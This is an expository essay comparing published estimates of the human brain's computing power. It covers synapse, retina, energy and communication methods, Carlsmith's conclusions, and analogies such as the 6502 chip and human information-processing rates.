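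The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives the computation needed for two well-known models. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the neuron's membrane, needs about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which aims to reproduce the pattern of spikes without modelling the ions, needs 13 FLOP. For 10^11 neurons, these come to about 10^17 and 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allowed 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, and judged that learning and the brain's other kinds of signal would probably fit within the same range.

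The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of ten, the firing rate for another ten, and the arithmetic per spike for a hundred. Better measurements could narrow the first two, but the third depends on which details of a neuron matter to what the brain does, and experts disagree about that. Carlsmith found that some start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biology and want evidence that a model can safely leave anything out.

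Neither side has much evidence. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

Merkle used the same method in 1989, multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. That firing rate is questionable, since Sandberg reports that an average above 3.1 impulses per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Merkle's multiplication gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapse operations per second.

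### Kurzweil's changing figures

Around 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. He said in Edge's *The Singularity* that the brain has a hundred trillion connections, all computing at the same time. His total requires each connection to perform 200 calculations per second. If each connection performed one calculation per spike at Carlsmith's average spike rates, the total would be only 10^13 to 10^14 calculations per second.

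The better-known figure of 10^16 cps comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book, where he relied mainly on the functional method. The engineer Lloyd Watts had built working models of brain regions that process sound, which needed about 10^11 cps. Kurzweil estimated that those regions were about a thousandth of the brain, which gave 10^14 cps for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum needed about 10^4 cps per neuron, which gave 10^15 cps for a brain of 10^11 neurons. He then adopted 10^16 cps to be on the safe side.

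On the *How to Create a Mind* page, Kurzweil describes the 2005 result as approximately 10^14 cps, with a range of 10^14 to 10^16 "to be conservative". The well-known 10^16 figure therefore includes a safety margin of up to 100 times. A higher estimate is the cautious choice for predicting when computers will be powerful enough, because it makes the predicted date later.

The 2005 book also gives 10^19 cps for a simulation detailed enough to capture a particular person's memories, skills and personality. Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 10^14 connections. He assumed that each connection could handle a new signal every five milliseconds, for a total of about 10^16 signals per second. He also assumed that each signal needed about 1,000 calculations to simulate what happens inside the neuron's branches. At Carlsmith's average firing rates, the same method would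 give 10^16 to 10^17 cps. Kurzweil's higher rate is easier to defend here than in his earlier estimate, since a detailed simulation may have to update a connection even when no spike arrives.

In 2012 Kurzweil used another method and again arrived at 10^14 cps. He proposed that the neocortex, the part of the brain he considers responsible for thinking, consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers. He assumed that each recogniser runs 100 cycles per second and performs 3,000 calculations per cycle, which gives a total of 9 × 10^13 cps. The estimate is only as reliable as his own theory of how the neocortex works.

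Kurzweil's 2024 book also uses 10^14 computations per second, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review by a programmer. The reviewer adds that if 10^14 proves too low, Kurzweil expects computers to become powerful enough for a more detailed simulation soon afterwards. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer* includes a passage in which Kurzweil recalls arguing for about 10^14 in a 1993 debate with Marvin Minsky. Some people still quote 10^16 as Kurzweil's estimate, which is a hundred times higher than the figure he now prefers.

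### What the brain's energy allows

Merkle also tried to estimate the number of operations from the energy that signals use. In many axons, a spike jumps between gaps in a fatty insulating layer, with about a millimetre from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does, and the neuron must then recharge it. Merkle put the capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so a jump costs

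½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

He assumed that about 10 of the brain's 25 watts go to useful computation, which pays for about 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

Merkle needed the typical distance between synapses along a signal's path to convert jumps into synapse operations. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. Merkle concluded that there is about one synapse per millimetre and that one jump corresponds to one synapse operation. But if the signal crosses only ten synapses, they are ten millimetres apart and the total falls to 2 × 10^14. Merkle concluded from this estimate, his synapse count and his retina calculation that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

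Sandberg describes a similar energy budget by the physicist Karlheinz Meier. In it, each spike uses about 10^-10 joules, so 10^11 neurons firing once a second use 10 watts. Each synaptic signal uses about 10^-14 joules, so 10^15 synapses that each receive one signal a second use another 10 watts. The total equals the 20 watts usually quoted for the brain, which leaves no energy for maintenance. But Sandberg reports that maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and other brain cells takes 38% of the brain's energy. If Meier's energy figures per spike and per signal are right, synapses probably receive fewer than 10^15 signals per second in total.

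These calculations use the energy that real neurons use. Physics also sets a minimum energy for certain steps in any computer, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. A step erases information if nobody could recover its input from its output. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 erases nothing, because flipping it again restores the original. But a circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 erases information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

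At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

(1.38 × 10^-23) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Dividing 20 watts by this energy gives about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

Sandberg's own limit is 1.6 × 10^22, because he puts the minimum energy at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. He states Landauer's formula correctly, but his energy figure matches the result of using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (about 0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (about 0.693). This error makes his limit about 2.3 times too high, which matters little because the limit is so far above most estimates.

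The energy limit caps how many bits the brain could erase, and the brain probably erases far fewer. One of Merkle's jumps uses over a million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Sandberg also cites a simple neuron model that loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per second, 10^11 such neurons would erase 10^11 bits per second, and the minimum power needed for that is less than a billionth of a watt.

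One gap in the argument from this ceiling to the number of FLOP/s a machine would need is that Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that erase information. A system that computed reversibly, so that every step could run backwards, could in theory perform many more operations with the same energy, though nobody has shown that brains compute this way.

The other gap is that imitating a physical process can take more steps than the process itself. Sandberg considers running the Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse, which would take about 10^21 FLOP/s with about 8,000 synapses per neuron. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the sum erases 32 bits, so even a perfectly efficient conventional computer would need about 90 watts at body temperature, more than four times what the brain uses. The ceiling applies to a machine only if it can match the brain without copying its physics so closely.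 Carlsmith doesn't consider the energy argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that a machine would need to exceed the ceiling, and some of the experts he consulted were quite confident of this.

### Information passing between neurons

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, published in 2015, estimates how fast the brain communicates internally, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). Engineers measure a computer's TEPS by having it search a large random network, following every link. A brain can't run this test, so AI Impacts counted each spike at a synapse as one traversed edge. It multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The fastest computer on the test at the time reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low end of that range.

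This method doesn't require an estimate of how much arithmetic each spike represents, but it assumes that a spike carries about as much information as a computer's step along a link. It also assumes that the average firing rate of neurons equals the average rate at synapses, which would be wrong if busy neurons have more synapses than quiet ones. The test networks have about 32 links per point, while neurons have thousands. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, because the amount of work depends mainly on the total number of links.

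To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers. The median machine reached 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts quotes the average ratio, 1.7, but calculates with the median, 1.9. Dividing by 1.7 would raise the results by about 12%.

The conversion is much less reliable than the TEPS estimate. In effect, it assigns about 500 FLOP to each spike at a synapse, five times Carlsmith's highest value. That number reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic against communication in a few supercomputers, and there is no particular reason for brains to have the same balance. AI Impacts says it did not investigate how similar the balance is in brains and computers.

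### The estimates side by side

| Method | Author | Year | Unit | Result | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function: retina, scaled by volume | Moravec | 1998 | Instructions per second | 10^14 | The brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina and works like it throughout |
| Function: retina, scaled by neurons | From Moravec's figures | 1998 | Instructions per second | 10^12 | An average brain neuron does no more work than a retinal one |
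| Function: retina, scaled by neurons | Merkle | 1989 | Additions per second | 10^12 to 10^14 | The same, with a very uncertain neuron count |
| Function: models of hearing and the cerebellum | Kurzweil | 2005 | cps | 10^14 to 10^16 | Small regions are typical of the whole brain |
| Function: pattern recognisers | Kurzweil | 2012 | cps | 10^14 | The neocortex works as his theory proposes |
| Mechanism: synapses | Merkle | 1989 | Synapse operations per second | 10^16 | Neurons average 10 spikes per second |
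| Mechanism: connections | Kurzweil | About 2001 | cps | 2 × 10^16 | Every connection works 200 times per second |
| Mechanism: detailed simulation | Kurzweil | 2005 | cps | 10^19 | Each connection handles a signal every 5 milliseconds |
| Mechanism: synapses and firing decisions | Carlsmith | 2020 | FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | At most 100 FLOP capture the effect of a spike |
| Energy: cost of nerve impulses | Merkle | 1989 | Synapse operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | Signals cross one synapse per millimetre |
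| Energy: Landauer's minimum | Sandberg, corrected | 2016 | Bits erased per second | At most 7 × 10^21 | The brain does not compute reversibly |
| Communication | AI Impacts | 2015 | TEPS | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 | A spike is equivalent to one traversed edge |
| Communication, converted | AI Impacts | 2015 | FLOP/s | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | Brains balance arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do |

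The estimates in the table use different units, so equal numbers may not represent equal amounts of computing. Some of the highest published figures also estimate something different, the computing needed to simulate the brain in physical detail. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, estimated that this would take from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s as the level of detail increases.

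### Carlsmith's conclusion

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Both probabilities are his own judgments rather than statistical results. He found the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and he thought the reasons to expect a requirement below that range were stronger than the reasons to expect one above it.

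He asked readers not to put too much confidence in the numbers. His training is in philosophy, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question. The experts were not a representative sample, and he thought the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. He also left open how hard it would be to create the software.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain, which is easier to argue for than how much is necessary. If a machine could match the brain by imitating every spike, then the computing needed to imitate every spike is enough. Another program that works differently might do the same tasks with far less. Sandberg points out that a computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour, even though the person's brain is doing far more underlying computation.

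### Why agreement between the estimates is weak evidence

Many of the estimates fall between 10^13 and 10^17, and Kurzweil supported his 10^14 by pointing out that Moravec had reached the same number. But agreement among the estimates is not always independent confirmation, because many of them share inputs. Carlsmith, Merkle, Kurzweil and AI Impacts all multiply a number of synapses by a rate of activity, and AI Impacts' figure in FLOP/s is this same product with a different multiplier. If the brain had only a tenth as many synapses as they assume, these results would all fall by a factor of ten and would agree with one another as well as before.

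The researchers also relied on one another's work. Merkle cited Moravec's 1988 book to support his retina calculation and thanked Moravec for his comments. Sandberg repeated Merkle's range, and AI Impacts reproduced a table of earlier estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom had collected. A number that appears in four publications may therefore come from only one or two calculations.

The estimates also agree partly because of choices that could easily have been different. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 would drop to 10^12 if he scaled by neurons, and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 would drop to between 10^13 and 10^14 with realistic firing rates. Merkle's three methods gave results up to 10,000 times apart, and he combined them into a single range.

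The retina and synapse calculations are the closest to independent, since one starts from robot vision programs and the other from the anatomy and activity of neurons. With the multipliers discussed above, the retina calculations give about 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, and Carlsmith's synapse calculation gives 10^13 to 10^17. The ranges overlap between 10^13 and 10^14, but ranges this wide could easily overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

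## What do these estimates actually count?

An estimate of the brain's power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) gives the amount of arithmetic that some computer program would need to do what a brain does. The brain itself performs no floating-point operations, since its neurons work by moving ions across membranes and releasing chemicals. Carlsmith points out that his estimates don't assume any similarity between brains and computers, only that a computer that does enough arithmetic can do the same tasks. The figure depends on which program we have in mind and how closely it has to match the brain.

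### Bricks for a steel bridge

Carlsmith compares the problem to asking whether a pile of bricks is big enough to bridge a river when the only existing bridge is steel. We could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough. We still wouldn't know the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer. And if somebody asked how many bricks the steel bridge was "equivalent" to, we would have to ask what they meant by that.

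According to Carlsmith, "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" can mean four things. The simplest is the fewest FLOP/s a machine needs to do the brain's tasks by any method, which is probably what Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind. We can't work out this minimum from the brain alone, just as we can't work out the least steel a bridge needs by examining the steel bridge. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain is better evidence about the minimum than the bridge comparison suggests, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

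The phrase can also mean the amount needed to do the tasks in a brain-like way. This rules out shortcuts, but somebody has to decide how brain-like the program must be. A program with a counterpart for every ion channel needs far more computing than one with a counterpart for every spike. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to choose a standard that isn't arbitrary, and a very loose standard would allow almost any method.

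A forecaster may instead want to know how much computing is needed by a system that people could find through engineering or training, since an efficient program is no use if nobody can discover it. That amount depends on researchers' search methods, data and budget, which we can't learn by measuring the brain.

Finally, people sometimes want to rate the brain as they would a computer. A chip's designers can count its arithmetic circuits and multiply by its clock speed, but a brain has neither, so we would have to choose which events in the brain count as operations. Carlsmith argues that such analogies either raise new problems or turn into one of the earlier questions, about doing the tasks or doing them in a brain-like way.

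Two people could therefore quote figures a thousandfold apart without disagreeing about any fact of neuroscience.

Estimates that scale up from a machine doing one of the brain's jobs have a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what the job is. Carlsmith started with a program that labels photographs about as accurately as people do. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. To scale this up, he had to guess how much of the brain's visual cortex was doing the same job, and how much larger the program would have to be to match people fully. His guesses gave totals from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, its activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. A program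 that locates several objects in a picture, which may be closer to what the visual cortex does, needs about 300 times as much computing as the one that only labels it.

### How much detail to copy

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to copy a human brain at different levels of detail:

| What the program tracks | Number of items | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
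|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^15 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each small piece of a neuron | 10^16 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in each piece | 10^18 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
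| States and locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Random motion of single molecules | 10^25 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

They multiplied the number of items by the operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. For single molecules, this is 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 = 10^43. Carlsmith noticed that the table lists 10^18 for individual neurons, although the inputs in that row multiply to 10^19. This tenfold error makes little difference in a table whose highest figure is 10^28 times its lowest. Of those 28 factors of ten, 12 come from tracking more items, 13 from updating them more often and only 3 from using more operations per update.

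All eight rows describe the same brain. We can use facts about the brain to choose a row only if we know which details affect what it does. At a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the right level of detail was between individual spikes and small molecules, a range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They were not a representative group of neuroscientists. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute draws the level at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrical simulation, because nobody knows the right one. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain to estimate how many brains the world's computers could match, but concedes that the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer".

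Estimates can also differ widely at the same level of detail. Counting one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s on Carlsmith's figures. A program that checks every synapse once a millisecond needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, although most checks find no new spike. Carlsmith's main range relies heavily on the assumption that a program can skip the moments when no spike arrives.

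More computation doesn't always make a neuron model behave more realistically. Sandberg and Bostrom include Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of how many biological features, such as particular firing patterns, different models can reproduce. Izhikevich's own model reproduces 21 features and the Hodgkin-Huxley model 19, although the latter needs about 90 times as much arithmetic. Someone who only wants the right spikes might therefore avoid 99% of the arithmetic by using Izhikevich's model, but a researcher studying a drug that blocks ion channels would still need the Hodgkin-Huxley model, because it includes the ions.

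### The cost of imitating one neuron

The best-known evidence that the usual estimates are too low comes from a study of a single cell. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes to the millisecond.

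Beniaguev and colleagues first tried the method on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when it reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. The detailed neuron needed a network seven layers deep with 128 channels per layer. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response at one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. After the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

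Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his main range.

This total is probably much too high as an estimate of what a machine needs, because there is no reason to think that each of the cerebellum's tiny cells needs as large a network as one of the cortex's biggest cells. Counting only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons reduces the total to about 3 × 10^20. Beniaguev and colleagues also describe their network as an upper limit, because a smaller one might perform as well.

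Landauer's limit gives another reason to doubt that the brain does anything like this much arithmetic, since 2 × 10^21 conventional 32-bit operations per second would need at least 190 watts, over nine times what the brain uses. Much of the network's arithmetic is therefore needed only because its parts are poorly suited to imitating a neuron. As Carlsmith puts it, needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean that a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by trying to teach a single living neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons compute far more than simple models assume.

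The computation needed to imitate a neuron also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. In an earlier study of a different detailed neuron model, which Carlsmith cites, a two-layer network accounted for 94% of the variation in the neuron's output, and a one-layer network for 82%. Even 94% may not be enough if the brain's abilities depend on the exact millisecond of each spike, but the large network is unnecessary if they depend mostly on how often neurons fire. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much exact timing matters, and the answer may differ between parts of the brain.

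Dendrites may also raise the operation count less than their complexity suggests. A simple neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 1,000 operations to add them and perhaps another 10 to decide whether to fire, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested this argument to Carlsmith. It works if the program simulating the neuron updates every input at every time step. If the program processes inputs only when spikes arrive, but still has to update each branch every millisecond, the branches could increase the total a hundredfold or more.

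*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) uses recordings from real neurons and finds that a neuron's activity depends on each of its inputs separately rather than on complex interactions between them. That would favour simpler models. A machine also may not need to match the complexity of real neurons. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) compares artificial networks built from simple and complex units and finds that the best complexity depends on the total budget, with larger budgets favouring more complex units. A machine could therefore do the brain's tasks with fewer, more complex units than the brain uses, or with more, simpler ones.

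### One chip, five ratings

With a machine that people understand completely, we can see how much the choice of level matters. The 6502 is a processor from the 1970s that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. It has 3,510 transistors in the reconstruction that researchers use. Suppose it runs at a million clock cycles per second, which is about right for those machines, and takes four cycles per instruction on average. The other assumptions in the table are round numbers of the right general size:

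| What we count | Assumption | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations the chip can perform | 1,000 cycles each, since it has no circuit for them | 1,000 |
| The chip's own instructions | 4 cycles each | 250,000 |
| Operations to imitate the chip instruction by instruction | 40 per instruction | 10 million |
| Operations to simulate its transistors as on-off switches | 2 updates per cycle, 10 operations per transistor | 70 billion |
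| Operations to simulate the changing voltages in its transistors | A billion updates per second, 100 operations per transistor | 350 trillion |

The highest rating is 350 billion times the lowest, though the chip is the same in every row. Each figure is correct for a different purpose. Someone choosing a computer for scientific calculation in 1976 would have needed the first figure, and someone writing a program to run old Atari games on a laptop needs the third. Someone who only wants to play Donkey Kong could rewrite the game for another machine without using any of these figures.

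Scientists who found the chip without knowing what an instruction was could count its transistors, measure how often they switched and estimate that matching it would take 70 billion operations per second. That would be enough, but it is 7,000 times more than they would need if they understood the instructions. Estimates that count the brain's synapses also start from its parts, and nobody knows whether the brain has a simpler level of description like the chip's instructions.

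An estimate could also be too low if it leaves out something important, such as what happens in the dendrites. A program can treat the 6502's transistors as switches because engineers designed the chip so that small variations in voltage would not affect its results. Nobody designed neurons so that everything except their spikes could be ignored.

### Why complete data may not reveal the right level

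In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on this chip. They had its complete wiring diagram and a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They applied the methods to the chip while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

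They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Losing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors perform simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need when another did not, though a researcher might wrongly conclude from the results that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

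Other methods gave equally plausible and misleading results. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in controlling brightness. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms much like those of brain waves. One analysis identified the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but none of the methods revealed that the chip fetches instructions from memory and carries them out in turn.

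Complete data on 3,510 identical transistors did not reveal the chip's instructions, so complete data on billions of neurons might not reveal which events in a brain matter. However, Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from processors to brains, and say the tests might have worked better if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running games. According to a comment from Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, we also don't know whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's.

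Neuroscientists have sometimes found the right level. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that the responses of single neurons can reveal the brain's method when biological constraints limit the possible methods. For example, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges helped researchers understand image-recognition networks. Carlsmith describes a neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects. The electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body appear to compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A detailed simulation of the cell might need millions of operations per second, but a program that used the formula could get the same result with a few operations each time.

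Even for a well-understood circuit, it can be hard to say what a copy has to preserve. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce rhythms that control the stomach's muscles. Fairly simple models reproduce these rhythms, and circuits with very different synapse strengths can produce nearly the same rhythms. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its detailed biology also helps it change smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot do. Whether the simple models are good enough depends on whether a copy has to reproduce those changes too.

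### What a single rate leaves out

Even for an ordinary computer, a figure in FLOP/s leaves out, among other things, the precision of the numbers. According to Sharma, Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 4 trillion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers and about 40 trillion on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, while one study that Carlsmith cites suggests that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. The gap between the chip and the brain could therefore look several times larger or smaller depending on which rating we used.

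A computer also needs enough memory. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network about the size of a human brain, with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program recalculated each connection every time it was used. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The method worked only because he had used a rule to generate the connections. A copy of a particular person's brain would have to store them.

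Estimates of the brain's memory vary even more than most estimates of its speed. Sharma uses about 10^15 bytes, based on the number of synapses. In a 1986 estimate listed by Sandberg and Bostrom, the psychologist Thomas Landauer instead started from how fast people learn, which he put at about 2 bits per second while awake. Over a lifetime this comes to 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or about 190 megabytes. Sharma's figure is about five million times larger because Sharma counts what the synapses could store, while Landauer counts what people seem to remember.

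Moving data can be a tighter limit than arithmetic or memory capacity. Sharma reports that each of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which entered volume production in 2026, can perform about 5 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That is 50 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a brain. But the chip can fetch only about 22 trillion bytes per second from its memory. Suppose a program stores each synapse's weight as one byte and, whenever a spike arrives, fetches the weight and does one addition. The chip can then handle at most 2.2 × 10^13 spikes per second, about one 2,300th of its rated speed. At 10^15 spikes per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, fetching the weights alone would take about 45 of these chips.

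AI companies partly avoid this limit by fetching a weight once and using it to serve many users at once. A program that copied one brain would have only one stream of activity, so it could not reuse each fetched weight as much. Spreading the copy over many chips would give it more memory and faster access, but the chips would have to exchange spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom describe communication between processors as a major bottleneck in brain simulations, because each neuron connects to thousands of others.

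Most computers keep memory and processing apart, and use time and energy moving data between them. A brain avoids much of this movement because a synapse both stores its weight and applies it. Adam Marblestone, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Carlsmith that this difference could add significant overhead for a computer. Carlsmith's estimates leave out such limits, so he warns that readers can't tell from the estimates alone whether a particular computer could match a brain. Specialised hardware that puts memory next to processing could close some of the gap, so these limits apply to particular machines and not to computers in general.

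### Is it useful to know how much is enough?

Defenders of the estimates can accept most of these points. To find out if computers are powerful enough to match the brain, they need an amount of computation that would be enough, even if it isn't the only such amount or the smallest. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, it doesn't matter that a better program might need only 10^12, or that a molecule-by-molecule copy would need 10^43. Similarly, anyone with a computer that performs 70 billion suitable operations per second can be confident of reproducing the 6502, even though 10 million would do.

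This is a good answer to the complaint that there is no single correct figure, but the claim that an amount is enough depends on evidence that some program would work with that amount. For the 6502 the evidence is conclusive, because people have run the simulation and the games start. Nobody has run a program that copies a human brain's neurons and behaves like a person, so the claim that 10^15 operations per second is enough rests on a judgement that the details it leaves out don't matter. Including more detail makes the claim safer but less useful, because the figures that real computers can reach are the ones that depend most on unproven simplifications. Few people who accept that a computer could match the brain at all would doubt that simulating every molecule is enough, but no one could build a computer that performs the 10^43 operations per second this would take.

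Not having the software weakens some estimates more than others. An estimate that counts synapses at least suggests the outline of a program, which is to copy the brain's wiring and run the copy. People reconstructed the 6502 chip this way, by photographing it and tracing its connections, and they could simulate it without working out how Donkey Kong was written. Someone could in principle copy a brain without understanding it, but in practice they would also have to know how each neuron responds to its inputs. The chip has one type of transistor, which follows a known rule, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom consider working out these properties from images of brain tissue the hardest and least understood part of the problem.

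Estimates scaled up from the retina or from an image-recognition program include no such outline. They suggest how fast a whole-brain program written in a similar style might run, but not how to write the parts for planning or conversation. The missing program is not a fatal objection, because training can produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. But researchers then need to know how much computation and data the training would take, and they can't work that out from an estimate of the brain's running compute alone.

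The defence therefore supports the conditional claim that a certain amount of arithmetic is probably enough to run a suitable program, if one exists and the machine has enough memory and bandwidth. This is useful against the argument that matching the brain must take far more arithmetic than computers can provide. It gives much weaker support to the prediction that a machine will match the brain once it reaches a certain speed, because someone must also find the program.

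## Does a higher figure mean a more capable mind?

A fast machine accomplishes little without the right program, so a system that performs more operations per second is not necessarily better at a particular task. Arithmetic is an extreme example. A 32-bit whole number can have up to ten decimal digits, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes about 200 steps. At one step per second, a person needs a little over three minutes, or 0.005 multiplications per second. A processor multiplies two 32-bit numbers in a single operation.

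Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. That is 2 × 10^17 times the person's rate of deliberate multiplication. Practice makes little difference on this scale, since someone who needed only 20 seconds per multiplication would still be 2 × 10^16 times slower.

The gap shows that we can't convert a whole system's total operations per second into its speed at one task. It doesn't show that the brain estimate is too high. Suppose a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s copied a person's brain exactly. The copied person would be as slow at arithmetic as the original, so in the 200 seconds they took to complete one multiplication, the computer would perform 2 × 10^17 floating-point operations. Those operations would go into imitating neurons, and the copied person would have no way to use the computer's arithmetic circuits directly.

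### Ten bits per second

People might do better at tasks more suited to them than long multiplication. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) compared many such tasks by the information they involve, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They concluded that people process about 10 bits per second, almost regardless of the task. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of this rate as the number of binary decisions a person makes in a second.

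To measure it, they worked out how many different actions a person could have taken, ignored differences that don't matter to the task, and divided the resulting number of bits by the time taken. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it has no effect on the text. Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of memory, in which the speed of the fingers cannot be the limit:

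| Record performance | Information taken in | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising 0s and 1s | 1,467 digits, or 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2^65 positions, or 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | One of about 2^226 orders, or 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

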